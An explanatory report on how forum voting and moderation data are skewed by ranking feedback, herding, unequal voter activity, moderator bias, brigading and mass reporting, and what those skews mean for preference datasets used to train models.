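Voters, like curators, judge only what they read. Most forums put the highest-voted replies first, which creates a feedback loop. An early upvote moves a reply up the page, where more people see it and some of them upvote it too.

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula that Reddit used in 2014 to order the posts within a subreddit:

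hot score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes)/750

Reddit ranks posts using the base-10 logarithm of their net score. A post needs ten times the net score to make up for being 12.5 hours older. Going from 1 point to 10 lifts a post as much as going from 10 to 100, so the earliest voters have far more influence over its position than later ones. Reddit ranks comments by a different rule that also uses votes, and by default a thread displays only its top 200 comments.

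Suppose two replies are equally good, and each gets an upvote from 10% of the people who see it. Every hour 100 people open the thread. All 100 see the top reply, and 40 scroll down to the other. If one stray vote puts reply A on top, A gains about 10 upvotes an hour and B gains about 4. After five hours A has 51 upvotes and B has 20. A developer who keeps only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2 would keep this pair and label A the better reply.

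Readers in this example ignore the score itself. If readers also upvote a reply because others have, which researchers call herding, the gap grows further. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) points out that the effects of position and herding are hard to tell apart on sites that sort by votes, because a reply's score and position change together.

### What one extra vote does

A comment may also score high because it is good. To separate the effect of earlier votes from that of quality, researchers have cast votes at random and tracked the votes that followed. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment of this kind on 101,281 comments at an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Each comment received an upvote, a downvote or no vote.

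In an experiment reported by MIT News, the next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had been given an extra upvote, and the final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average. The site sorted comments by time, not score, so the extra vote could not have moved a comment up the page, which makes this the cleanest measurement of herding alone. Extra downvotes had no lasting effect on average, because they attracted both more downvotes and enough upvotes to cancel them out.

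Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the random votes drew more people into voting and changed how they voted. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in discussions of economics, IT, general news or "fun". The effect may therefore be weaker in a programming forum than in a political one, though nobody has explained why the topics differ.

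In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself, where votes do affect position. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program voted at random on new posts and comments and recorded the scores four days later. After they subtracted their own votes, upvoted posts scored 11% higher on average than untreated ones, and downvoted posts scored 5% lower. Upvoted posts were also 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points.

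For comments, an upvote made no clear difference to the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37%. Glenski and Weninger suspect that one downvote can push a comment in a large thread out of the 200 that readers see. The result for comments is less secure than the one for posts. The program chose between an upvote, a downvote and no vote with equal probability, yet the three groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce such unequal groups, so some comments may have dropped out for reasons connected with the votes.

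In a newer experiment on how votes bring viewers, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (*Good Question!*, 2026) studied 22,856 Stack Overflow questions between June and October 2022 and gave some of them one or two anonymous upvotes. After four weeks, the upvoted questions averaged 88 views, compared with 75 for the untreated ones. Among questions unanswered when the experiment began, an upvote raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points. A second upvote had no detectable further effect.

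Extra votes on a question bring readers to the whole thread, so they shouldn't favor one reply over another. They mainly affect which threads become popular enough for a dataset. Extra votes on individual replies can change which reply in a pair scores higher, but there is less evidence about their effect. A 25% boost turns a score of 8 into 10, which changes the order only when two replies have similar scores. But 25% is an average for a site that didn't sort by score, and a single comment can gain much more or nothing.

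### How much quality still counts

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much of a song's success is luck by running the same music market several times with separate groups of people. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, who could listen to songs and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The researchers used a song's popularity among participants who saw no counts as the measure of its quality.

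In one version of the experiment, every participant saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the other, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a column with the most downloaded first. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and the same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. Sorting by popularity made both effects stronger, although the change from grid to column may have contributed. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

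Two years later, Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that for most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Stoddard describes a later analysis of the first experiment, which found that download counts influenced which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Popularity in the music market therefore seems to have worked by directing people's attention to certain songs. The comment experiment by Muchnik and colleagues suggests that popularity can also change people's judgment.

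Stoddard looked for the same pattern on Reddit and Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. He compared Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes within 30 minutes of being submitted. Whether such an article started on page one depended largely on what else was in the ranking at the time. Articles that started on page one ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for page two and 4 for page three. This difference is far larger than the average effect of a single random vote.

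Stoddard then estimated quality, which he defines as the score an article would get if the same number of people saw every article and nobody saw the votes. He recorded scores and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, and fitted a model in which

expected new votes = position effect × quality × age effect × score effect

Under this model, an article that gains many votes from a poor position must be good. Stoddard tested the method on the music data. Using only data from the eight worlds where people saw download counts, it did very well at predicting the relative popularity of songs among people who saw no counts.

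The correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, which was higher than Stoddard had expected. If quality and score follow bell curves, the better of two randomly chosen articles has the higher score about 69% of the time at a correlation of 0.54, and about 80% at 0.80. Preference labels based on score would therefore be wrong for between a fifth and a third of pairs, mostly those where the articles are of similar quality. These figures are for links, not replies, and they may be too favorable because Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that make up the score.

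Stoddard could estimate quality only for the articles that reached Hacker News's main ranking, which were 1,500 of the about 5,000 that people submitted during the study. Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech found in 2013 that 52% of the popular links on r/pics, a Reddit forum for pictures, had gone unnoticed the first time someone posted them. According to Nieman Lab, he suggested that the time of day, the title or the choice of subreddit might explain why the same link failed once and later succeeded. Reddit's general manager replied that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem."

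In *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, Olson (2015) found that about 52% of all Reddit posts from August 2014 ended with a score of 1 or less. He treats this as confirmation of Gilbert's result, but Gilbert counted links that later proved popular, whereas many of the posts Olson counted may have deserved no votes.

Reposting corrects some of the failures. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) describes a study of repeatedly posted pictures that supports the idea that high-quality content "speaks for itself". Stoddard likewise found that of the videos that did well on r/videos and had over a million YouTube views, 59% succeeded on their first submission and the rest on a later one. But people rarely repost a good reply to a cooking question. If nobody sees it the first time, it will probably keep its low score, and a preference dataset may record it as the worse answer.

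### Dividing votes by viewers

A developer who knows how many people saw each reply can compare replies by the share of viewers who upvoted them instead of by the number of upvotes. Suppose reply A has 60 upvotes from 1,000 viewers and reply B has 30 from 200. A has more upvotes, but B ranks higher by share, because 15% of its viewers upvoted it, compared with 6% of A's.

Another way to make the correction is inverse probability weighting, which divides each reply's votes by the probability e that a reader of the thread saw it:

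corrected votes = votes/e

If 1,000 people opened the thread, and all of them saw A but only 200 saw B, then e is 1 for A and 0.2 for B. Dividing each comment's votes by e leaves A at 60 and raises B from 30 to 150, an estimate of how many upvotes B would have received if everyone had seen it.

The result is only as good as the estimate of who saw what. Suppose the developer believes that 200 people saw B, but the true number is different:

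| People who really saw B | Share who upvoted B | Reply with the higher share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | B |
| 200 | 15% | B |
| 500 | 6% | Tie |
| 1,000 | 3% | A |

The label is right as long as fewer than 500 people saw B, so the true number of viewers can be almost 2.5 times the estimate before the correction picks the wrong reply. The margin for error is smaller when the two replies' shares are closer. If B had 14 upvotes instead of 30, its share would be 7%, and the label would be wrong if more than 233 people had seen B.

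When a reply has few viewers, a single friend of the author can decide the outcome. A reply with 3 upvotes from 10 viewers has a share of 30%, which beats both A and B, and each of its votes counts as 100. Developers can cap the weights, which brings back part of the original bias, or leave out replies with few viewers, which discards the neglected replies that the correction was supposed to help.

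Even exact view counts would not remove herding. Dividing votes by views would work well for the music market, where download counts seem to have changed only which songs people tried. It would not undo the effect that Muchnik and colleagues found, because there the viewers voted differently. Viewers may also differ by a reply's position. Someone who reads to the bottom of a thread probably cares more about the subject than someone who reads only the top reply, and may upvote more or less readily.

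Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, try to correct for position and herding together. Their model uses the order in which votes arrived on Stack Exchange and predicts whether each vote will be positive:

P(upvote) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)

Here q is the quality of the answer, R is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, L is its relative length, and D is its rank on the page, with 1 at the top. The model learns q and the weights λ, ν and β from the votes. An upvote counts for more if the answer is far down the page or if the vote goes against the majority. In a small test with two answers that each had three upvotes, the one that had always been in second place got a slightly higher quality estimate (0.486 versus 0.466).

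Since nobody knows the answers' true quality, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how helpful each one was. In about 81% of 120 communities, the corrected ranking agreed with GPT-4o better than the ranking by net score did. On the politics site, the net score put two answers in the same order as GPT-4o about 54% of the time, compared with about 63% for the corrected ranking. GPT-4o is only a substitute for a careful human judge, but 54% is hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Stoddard found stronger correlations, but they concern what voters would like under fair conditions, which may differ from what a careful judge finds helpful.

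Liu and colleagues' method also uses only the votes people cast. It can't account for readers who saw an answer and didn't vote, so it doesn't replace a count of viewers.

### What posting times leave uncorrected

Without view counts, developers have to rely on posting times. The Stanford dataset requires the winner to be the later reply, which prevents a head start from deciding a pair but doesn't remove the effect of position. In the example of two equally good replies, suppose A appeared one minute after B and got the stray vote. The rule would keep the pair and count A's 51 to 20 lead as a win despite B's head start.

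A later reply can also have the larger audience, for example if someone posts it just before the thread reaches Reddit's front page. Once a later reply has overtaken an earlier one, the feedback loop widens the gap. The rule therefore identifies the winner more reliably than it measures the margin, which matters for developers who use score ratios to select pairs or soften labels.

DialogRPT's one-hour limit between replies has the same weakness. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, upvotes on comments had a clear effect if they came within the first half hour, and little or none after an hour. Two replies posted 50 minutes apart can therefore differ widely, by chance, in the votes they get during their first half hour.

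Some communities make herding harder. Tausczik and Cupani explain in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* that since 2013, Reddit's moderators have been able to hide comment scores for a fixed period. Votes from subreddits that hide scores may be somewhat more independent, but if comments are still sorted by votes, readers can guess which ones are ahead, and the top comments still get the most attention.

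### Why public logs are not enough

Fully correcting a score for timing, position and earlier votes would require each reply's position over time, the number of people who saw it there, and the time of every vote. Public copies of Reddit threads usually contain none of this. Stack Overflow shows how many times a question has been viewed, but not how many people read each answer.

Researchers can reconstruct part of the history by visiting a page repeatedly, as Stoddard did, but position and score are still hard to separate. For r/news and r/pics, his full model implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. He dropped the effect of the displayed score for those two subreddits, so their quality estimates include the effects of any herding.

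Reddit has also made such data harder to collect. At the time of Stoddard's study, it altered the displayed upvote and downvote counts to confuse spammers, but kept the difference between the counts accurate. Stoddard had to train a separate model to estimate the real counts. Reddit then replaced them with a score and a percentage of upvotes, and provided the percentage for only one post at a time. Collecting it for 1,000 posts took 1,000 requests instead of one, which made regular snapshots impossible within Reddit's limits.

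The platforms are much better placed to study this. They know which replies they sent to each reader, though not which ones the reader looked at, and they can measure the effect of position directly by shuffling the order for a small share of visitors. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg that Glenski and Weninger describe, random order produced the least biased ratings. It also showed readers a lot of uninteresting material, so a site has good reason to shuffle only a few of its pages.

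## How do the people who vote, report and moderate skew the record?

Even if every reply reached the same number of readers, some readers would have more influence over its score because they vote on nearly everything, while most rarely vote. A few readers become moderators and can remove other people's posts.

### Who votes

Reddit doesn't publish who cast which vote, but it has let users make their own voting history public. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, built from these public votes, that predicts whether particular members of a community would upvote a post. The sample contains almost 2 million votes on 518,798 posts from 18 subreddits, on subjects such as politics, science, jokes and gender. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, so on average they each voted about 55 times as often as the other users.

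Each user gets one vote per post, so no active user can decide a score alone, but together active users cast most of the votes. Suppose they make up 10% of users and cast 85% of the votes, and 60% of them prefer jokes to serious answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 42% of all users prefer jokes, but 57% of the votes come from people who do. A model trained on those votes would learn to favor jokes, even though most users prefer serious answers.

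The 86% figure may not apply to all of Reddit. People who publish their votes are unusual, and someone who rarely voted in these 18 subreddits may have voted often in others. The votes were also on posts that start threads, not on replies.

A post's score is only a rough guide to what any one person thinks of it. The Cura model predicted individual votes correctly 82% of the time, compared with 66% for the majority vote. However, upvotes made up 74% of the total, so if the test votes had the same mix, always guessing "upvote" would have been right 74% of the time, and the model's advantage would be smaller than it looks. When He and colleagues had the model select posts for r/teenagers on behalf of members who were also active in r/Feminism, the resulting page was clearly different from the one for members active in r/MensRights. The ordinary score adds both groups' votes together. Bridging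 tries to solve this problem by rewarding approval from people who usually disagree.

Several estimates place Reddit's users left of center in American politics, but they differ on how far. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) classified users by where they commented and how well their comments scored in three left-leaning and three right-leaning subreddits. It counted 1,223,229 left-leaning users and 367,363 right-leaning ones, or 77% to 23%. That probably overstates the imbalance, because the left-leaning group includes r/politics, the site's largest political forum. The method also leaves out anyone whose comments won no net approval on their own side. In a survey of active r/politics members for *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, 58.6% described themselves as liberal.

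### Opinions that people keep to themselves

The same survey, which covers 12 political subreddits, shows whose views are most likely to be missing from the log. Participants chose the side they agreed with on subjects such as abortion, affirmative action and military spending, and estimated whether most of the subreddit agreed with them. They then rated how likely they would be to post that opinion, or to upvote it if someone else posted it.

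Participants were likely to post about half of the opinions they thought the majority shared, but only 27.9% of those they thought the majority didn't share. They were likely to upvote 83.0% of the first group and 65.4% of the second. They agreed with all of these opinions, so the gap in upvoting reflects how popular they thought an opinion was, not whether they agreed with it.

To see what this does to the data, imagine a subreddit in which 60 members hold one view, 40 hold the other, and everyone knows which is more popular:

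| | Majority view | Minority view | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Likely to post their view | 30 | 11 | 27% |
| Likely to upvote it | 50 | 26 | 34% |

Votes represent minority opinions better than comments do, probably because voting is anonymous. Participants would upvote about half of the minority opinions they were unwilling to post. But they can upvote an opinion only if somebody else posts it, and a developer can't recover opinions that nobody posted by adjusting vote scores.

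These numbers come from what 58 Americans said they would do, and the gap in upvoting was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and subreddits. There is some evidence from actual behavior. In r/politics, 74.4% of the shared links leaned liberal, while 58.6% of members call themselves liberal. The other members may be staying silent, or liberal members may simply enjoy posting links more. A news outlet's leaning is also only a rough measure of the opinion of the person who links to it.

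Survey participants were less willing to post unpopular opinions in subreddits where moderators removed a larger share of posts. The share ranged from 16.0% in r/conspiracy to 41.5% in r/changemyview. The researchers had expected strict moderation to make people with unpopular opinions feel safer. People may fear that moderators will remove their comments too, but this kind of survey can't establish the cause.

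### How people become moderators

On Reddit, whoever creates a community becomes its first moderator and can appoint others, and ordinary members don't vote on who moderates. Stack Exchange's sites elect their moderators, and users with enough reputation points can take part.

Reddit's moderators write and enforce their community's rules. According to *The Federalists of the Internet*, a law review article, they may adopt any rule that doesn't conflict with Reddit's own policy, and they have wide discretion over what to remove and whom to ban. In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) used archived moderator lists to reconstruct who had moderated the 10,000 largest subreddits, and found that the average moderator had served for more than four years. A removal log that covers several years may therefore reflect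 the judgment of the same few people throughout.

Some people moderate many large communities at once. Since late March 2026, Reddit has been phasing in a rule that limits each moderator to five communities with more than 100,000 weekly visitors. Reddit explained in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that "distinct communities require distinct leaders". It said the rule affects 0.1% of active moderators, but moderators interviewed for Ars Technica's *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* objected, and one warned that the change would "break the site".

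The limit affects only a tenth of a percent of moderators, but each of them moderated at least six of the largest communities. If Reddit has about 100,000 moderators, an older estimate, that is about 100 people who together held at least 600 positions. This matters when a developer treats agreement between subreddits as evidence of a widely shared norm. Two communities may remove the same kind of comment because their members independently object to it, or because one person moderates both and uses the same AutoModerator patterns.

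### Political bias in removals

If moderators remove opinions they dislike, a model trained on removals could learn their politics along with their rules. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) tests whether moderators do this on Reddit. The study covered more than 600 million comments from over a hundred communities, according to *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024). Huang describes these communities as local subreddits, a sensible choice because a forum for a place has less reason than a party's forum to exclude one side.

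The researchers estimated the political leanings of users and moderators with language-processing software and network analysis, which infers people's traits from their connections. On a scale from 0 (firmly Republican) to 100 (firmly Democratic), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own political orientation. Huang said in an interview for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation…* (Godfrey, 2024) that the bias is not limited to one side.

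"Significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With hundreds of millions of comments, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so a developer can't tell from the word how many labels the bias affects. A developer can't tell from the average positions either, since there could be large disagreements within individual communities even though moderators are only four points to the left of users on average.

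Other explanations also fit the removal log. Readers may report opposing opinions more often, and the public record doesn't include their reports. People who expect a hostile audience may write more aggressively. A community may also have decided to exclude certain opinions. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* lists views for or against Donald Trump, depending on the subreddit, among the common reasons for removal. The paper's explanation is that moderators may remove such comments because they can derail a discussion, not because they find the opinion objectionable.

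### Bias that users notice and bias that they don't

In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues studied Big Issues Debate, a political forum on Ravelry, a site for people who knit and crochet. Conservatives are a minority there, and some openly accused the moderators of treating them unfairly. The forum is convenient for research because its moderators usually cross out the offending words and state a reason instead of deleting the post, so the text remains readable.

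The dataset contains 350,376 posts from 2007 to 2017. Readers can mark a post "agree" or "disagree", and the researchers counted a user as holding minority views if "disagree" marks outnumbered "agree" marks in most threads where that user posted. They also had to account for the possibility that these users behaved worse. A statistical language model sorted sentences by purpose, and three types were more common in moderated posts: personal opinions, short exclamations such as "le sigh", and sentences questioning or dismissing what others had said.

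Among posts with similar amounts of such language, the odds that moderators would cross something out were 5.7 times as high if the author held minority views. Yet Shen and colleagues call the effect small and its impact negligible. They measured a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

Both descriptions can be right, because moderators rarely cross anything out. Suppose majority users write 8,000 posts and minority users write 2,000, and the moderators act on 0.5% of the majority's posts:

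| | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Chance of moderation | 0.5% | 2.8% | |
| Moderated posts | 40 | 56 | 58% |

Moderators leave more than 97% of the minority's posts untouched, so the bias has little effect on what its members can say. But it can have a large effect on a training set. If a developer collects only moderated posts as bad examples, the minority will have written 58% of the text. A model could then learn to score conservative arguments lower, even though moderators left almost all of them alone.

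The difference may come from who flags posts rather than from moderator bias. In this group, moderators judge posts that readers have flagged, and Shen and colleagues point out that fewer people have a motive to flag the majority's posts. Suppose 80 readers belong to the majority and 20 to the minority, and each has a 1% chance of flagging a rude post from the other side. A rude minority post then has a 55% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99⁸⁰), compared with 18% for a rude majority post (1 − 0.99²⁰). If both sides are equally rude, even fair moderators would cross out about three times as large a share of the minority's posts.

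The complaints fit this explanation. Most users whose posts had been crossed out agreed that they had broken a rule, but objected that similar posts by other people had not been crossed out. In training data, the similar posts would be labelled "accepted".

### An experiment with the same comments for everyone

When everyone judges the same comments, unequal flagging can't explain a difference in the results. In *Censoring Political Opposition Online*, Ashokkumar, Talaifar and colleagues recruited people online, asked for their position on abortion, and measured how much they had made the cause part of their identity. Psychologists call this "identity fusion" and measure it with statements such as "I am one with the pro-life position".

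Two weeks later, the researchers invited the same people to help remove inappropriate comments from a new blog, without mentioning the earlier survey. The 223 people who completed both parts of the first study each read 40 comments: 15 pro-choice, 15 pro-life and 10 on other topics. The blog was made up, but participants believed that its administrator would delete whatever they marked.

| Share of comments deleted | From the other side | From their own side |
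|---|---|---|
| All participants | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| Weakly fused with the cause | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Strongly fused with the cause | 29.6% | 15.8% |

The gap was therefore about 5 percentage points overall, almost zero for weakly fused people and nearly 14 points for strongly fused ones. The study's regression implies a gap of about 9 points for strongly fused people. Strongly fused participants treated the two sides differently even when the comments were inoffensive, so rudeness doesn't explain their choices. Pro-life participants were more selective than pro-choice ones, but the researchers had not made the two sets of comments equally offensive, and the pro-life comments may have been milder.

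Two further studies, one about gun rights, gave similar results. Across all three, strongly fused participants deleted opposing comments about 13 to 18 percentage points more often than comments supporting their side, according to Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*. For weakly fused participants, the gap was 0 to 9 points.

A developer could build preference pairs from one moderator's decisions, each matching a comment the moderator kept with a deleted comment from the other side of the argument. If the moderator had strong identity fusion, the comment that agreed with the moderator would win between 60% and 70% of the pairs, depending on whether the estimate uses the regression or the percentages in the table. If the moderator had weak fusion, it would win about half. Developers can't measure moderators' identity fusion, but they can check whether one side of an argument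 keeps winning after controlling for insults and other obvious violations.

The experiment shows that this bias exists among ordinary people given very little guidance. It doesn't show how common the bias is among real moderators, who have written rules, colleagues and experience. People who volunteer to moderate a political forum may also care more about its cause than the average participant in the experiment did, which would make the bias worse.

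### Dialect and identity

Moderators and raters can also misjudge people because of their dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, a bias they had learned from human labels. Raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in, but forum moderators normally aren't told this. The models in the study are old, but the problem with the labels doesn't depend on the model.

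Oliver Haimson and colleagues surveyed social media users in 2021 and found that conservatives, transgender people and Black people all reported more removals than others, but of different kinds of content. Conservatives more often described removals of offensive posts or misinformation. Transgender participants reported losing posts that followed the rules or dealt with queer issues, and Black participants often reported losing posts about racism. A developer who looked only at removal rates would see three similar disparities, although some removals enforced a rule and others probably misapplied one. Because participants described their own removed posts, the survey can't show which removals were mistakes.

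Besides removing posts in a biased way, moderators may leave up posts that attack a group. Wadley reports that researchers who studied marginalized users on Reddit and the live-streaming site Twitch saw transphobic activity on Reddit and racist and misogynistic activity on Twitch, even though community moderators had tried to protect these users. A model trained on such a forum could learn from the removals that a group's way of speaking is unwelcome, and from the remaining posts that insults against the group are acceptable.

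### The moderators' side

Moderation that looks biased from outside can reflect a rule that the community wants. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes Chris Vargo and Toby Hopp's research on 20 popular news and politics subreddits. Vargo notes that some communities encourage incivility, such as sports forums where fans insult a rival team, while others don't allow it. Moderators who remove insults in one community and keep them in another may be applying each community's standards correctly.

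Guo and Caine found evidence that moderators can be even-handed. They compared ordinary accounts with temporary, anonymous ones known as "throwaways". Moderators removed more of what the throwaway accounts posted, but those accounts also broke the rules more often, and Guo and Caine concluded that moderators treated both kinds of account alike. Bias against political opinions is much harder to check this way, because people disagree about what counts as a violation.

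Reddit users criticize their moderators more often than they praise them. Weld and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.89 million posts and comments in which users discussed their own community's moderators. About 40% were negative and 9% were positive. Satisfied members have little reason to mention moderators, so these figures don't show how members feel overall. Opinions were worst in news and meme communities and best in hobby communities. They were also better where each moderator had fewer posts and comments to deal with, which suggests workload is part of the problem. The researchers also tried to count complaints about bias, but their classifier wasn't accurate enough.

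To help moderators with their workload, Reddit now offers Rules Hub, which uses AI to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Moderators decide whether the AI can remove posts or only flag them (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). This could make enforcement more consistent, but any bias in the AI's judgment would affect every community that uses it.

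Removals can also improve what people write next. A study of about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits, described by the University of Florida, found that people whose posts moderators had removed later broke fewer rules and wrote better posts, especially if they received an explanation. The researchers measured quality partly by upvotes, so "better" may partly mean closer to what the community already liked. But Huang and colleagues found that after removals, users wrote less about politics in the same community. A later copy of the forum would contain fewer violations and possibly fewer dissenting opinions, and a developer would have no removed comments as evidence of any missing dissent.

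## How do brigading and mass reporting distort the data, and how much reaches the model?

Some of the distortion in voting and moderation data is deliberate and coordinated. In brigading, a group from inside or outside a community acts together to vote or comment in one direction. Its members may all be real people with one account each, such as football fans who follow a link to a rival club's forum and downvote everything there. Purchased and automated votes come from accounts that one person or company controls, so a hundred votes may represent a single opinion. In mass reporting, many accounts flag the same post or person to get that post or person removed.

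If a developer could identify votes from fake accounts, deleting them would bring the scores closer to the community's judgment. Brigading by real people, such as rival fans, is harder to correct because they really do dislike the comments they vote down, so the developer has to decide whose opinions the data should represent.

### What platforms count as manipulation

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) documents how platforms define prohibited manipulation differently. Reddit has one broad category, "content manipulation", for spam, community interference, vote manipulation and other attempts to promote content artificially. Facebook's 2019 definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" applies only if fake accounts are central to the operation, which leaves out a brigade of real users. In 2021 Facebook added "coordinated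 social harm", which covers networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break its rules and cause harm.

Reddit's manipulation category is so broad that its totals are hard to use. Axios' *Reddit removed 6% of content on its platform in 2020* (2021) reports that manipulation accounted for 99% of the content removed in 2020. Moderators also remove insults, duplicates and off-topic posts, so the figure probably covers only what the company's own staff removed. Most of that content may have been ordinary spam, and the percentage doesn't measure how many votes were fake.

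In June 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the company revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day, according to PPC Land (2026). Reddit's automated systems also catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day, as Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports, which works out to about 80 revoked votes for each post or comment caught. But PPC Land's account gives neither the total number of votes on Reddit nor an estimate of the fake ones Reddit misses, so a developer can't use it to calculate what share of the remaining votes is fake.

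Revoking fake votes also doesn't undo all their effects. If they held a reply at the top of a thread for an hour, the genuine upvotes it collected there stay in its score.

### What detection finds and misses

Some manipulation is known only because the people responsible admitted it. Researchers from the consulting firm Thinkst used many fake accounts to manipulate votes in several subreddits, including r/worldnews, which had more than 6 million subscribers. They later apologized on Reddit, and Vice notes that the community might otherwise never have learned the details. In Glenski and Weninger's experiment, Reddit also left enough of the automated votes in place to change final scores.

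Larger measurements come from Twitter (now X), which used to publish archives of accounts it had suspended for taking part in organized influence campaigns. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) covers 43 campaigns that Twitter shut down between 2018 and 2021. The archives name the app used to post each tweet. After filtering out general-purpose and rarely used apps, the researchers had 496 apps and 8,597 accounts. They looked for apps with similar names, apps that shared accounts, and accounts that used similar apps.

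One group of 48 apps had nearly identical names and appeared in 12 unrelated campaigns, so the campaigns' organizers probably rented the same service. Another group of 33 apps belonged to a family of online games called RoundYearFun. The researchers gave one of these games access to a test account that had a single post. The app then followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts from others, without notifying the account's owner. Such likes should be especially hard to recognize as fake, because they can come from a real person's account with an ordinary history.

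The archives contain only the accounts that Twitter caught, so they can't show how many it missed. Outsiders can't repeat the study on newer campaigns because Twitter has since withdrawn the archives and the information about apps.

Forum votes are even harder to investigate. Pote and colleagues could also compare accounts by the links and hashtags they shared and the people they retweeted, all of which are public. Reddit's votes are anonymous, so a developer with a copy of a thread can't check whether the same 50 accounts voted on every comment. Moderators can read users' posting histories for signs of coordination, but Reddit now lets users hide their histories, and in 2025 moderators saw bot farms doing this. Hiding a history doesn't affect Reddit's own automated detection.

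A net score can hide even a large attack, because 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes give the same score of 5 as 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes. Reddit publishes the share of upvotes for a post but not for its comments, so *CommunityBench* (2026) uses the post's share to estimate each comment's vote counts. If 90% of the votes on a post are upvotes, a comment on it with a score of 5 should have about six votes in total, since 5/(2 × 0.9 − 1) = 6.25. A comment with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes from a brigade would get the same estimate, because the calculation assumes that the comment has the same share of upvotes as the post.

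### False reports

Mass reporting is harder to measure than fake voting because outsiders can't see the flags. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports a related abuse in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026), where people continue to exploit the system for reporting copyright violations and increasingly use AI to do so. Like a flag, a copyright notice can lead to the removal of another person's text, although it is a legal demand.

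How much mass reporting distorts training data depends on the moderators. In the invented forum with 10,000 comments, moderators judge 90% of reported comments correctly and remove 199 comments, 19 of them by mistake. Suppose a group now flags another 500 acceptable comments, all by people it dislikes. At the same 90% accuracy, the moderators wrongly remove 50 of them. The share of "removed" labels that are wrong rises from 9.5% to 28% (69 of 249), and almost three-quarters of the wrong labels are on comments by people the group targeted.

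The moderators also have to review 890 comments instead of 390, and if they rush, they will make more mistakes. On a forum that automatically hides any post with enough flags, the group can get a post hidden without a moderator making a mistake.

### How few votes it takes

Most forum replies get so few votes that a few accounts can change which one wins. On Stack Exchange, most replies have fewer than 10 upvotes and many have none, according to *WorldPM* (2025). In Glenski and Weninger's data, at least half of Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less, and most comments got no votes.

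Suppose reply A has 3 upvotes and reply B has 2. One more upvote for B produces a tie, and the pair drops out of the data because it has no winner. A second makes B the winner. If the score is 300 to 200, the same reversal takes 101 upvotes. Accounts that also downvote A can do it with about half as many people:

| Upvotes for A and B | Extra upvotes that make B win | Accounts needed if each also downvotes A | Extra upvotes that give B twice A's total |
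|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 and 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 300 and 200 | 101 | 51 | 400 |

The last column applies to developers who keep only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. With that filter, reversing a pair takes more votes, but four are still enough for the smallest pair. Soft labels are another way to limit the damage. With the formula from Cho and colleagues, two extra votes for B lower the target for A from 0.57 to 0.44, while a hard label would go from 1 to 0.

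If a question has six answers, manipulating one answer's score can change the result in all five pairs that include it. Popular threads are much harder to manipulate this way. In the raspberry thread, the enzyme reply won by 174 points, so reversing the result would take 175 upvotes for the losing reply.

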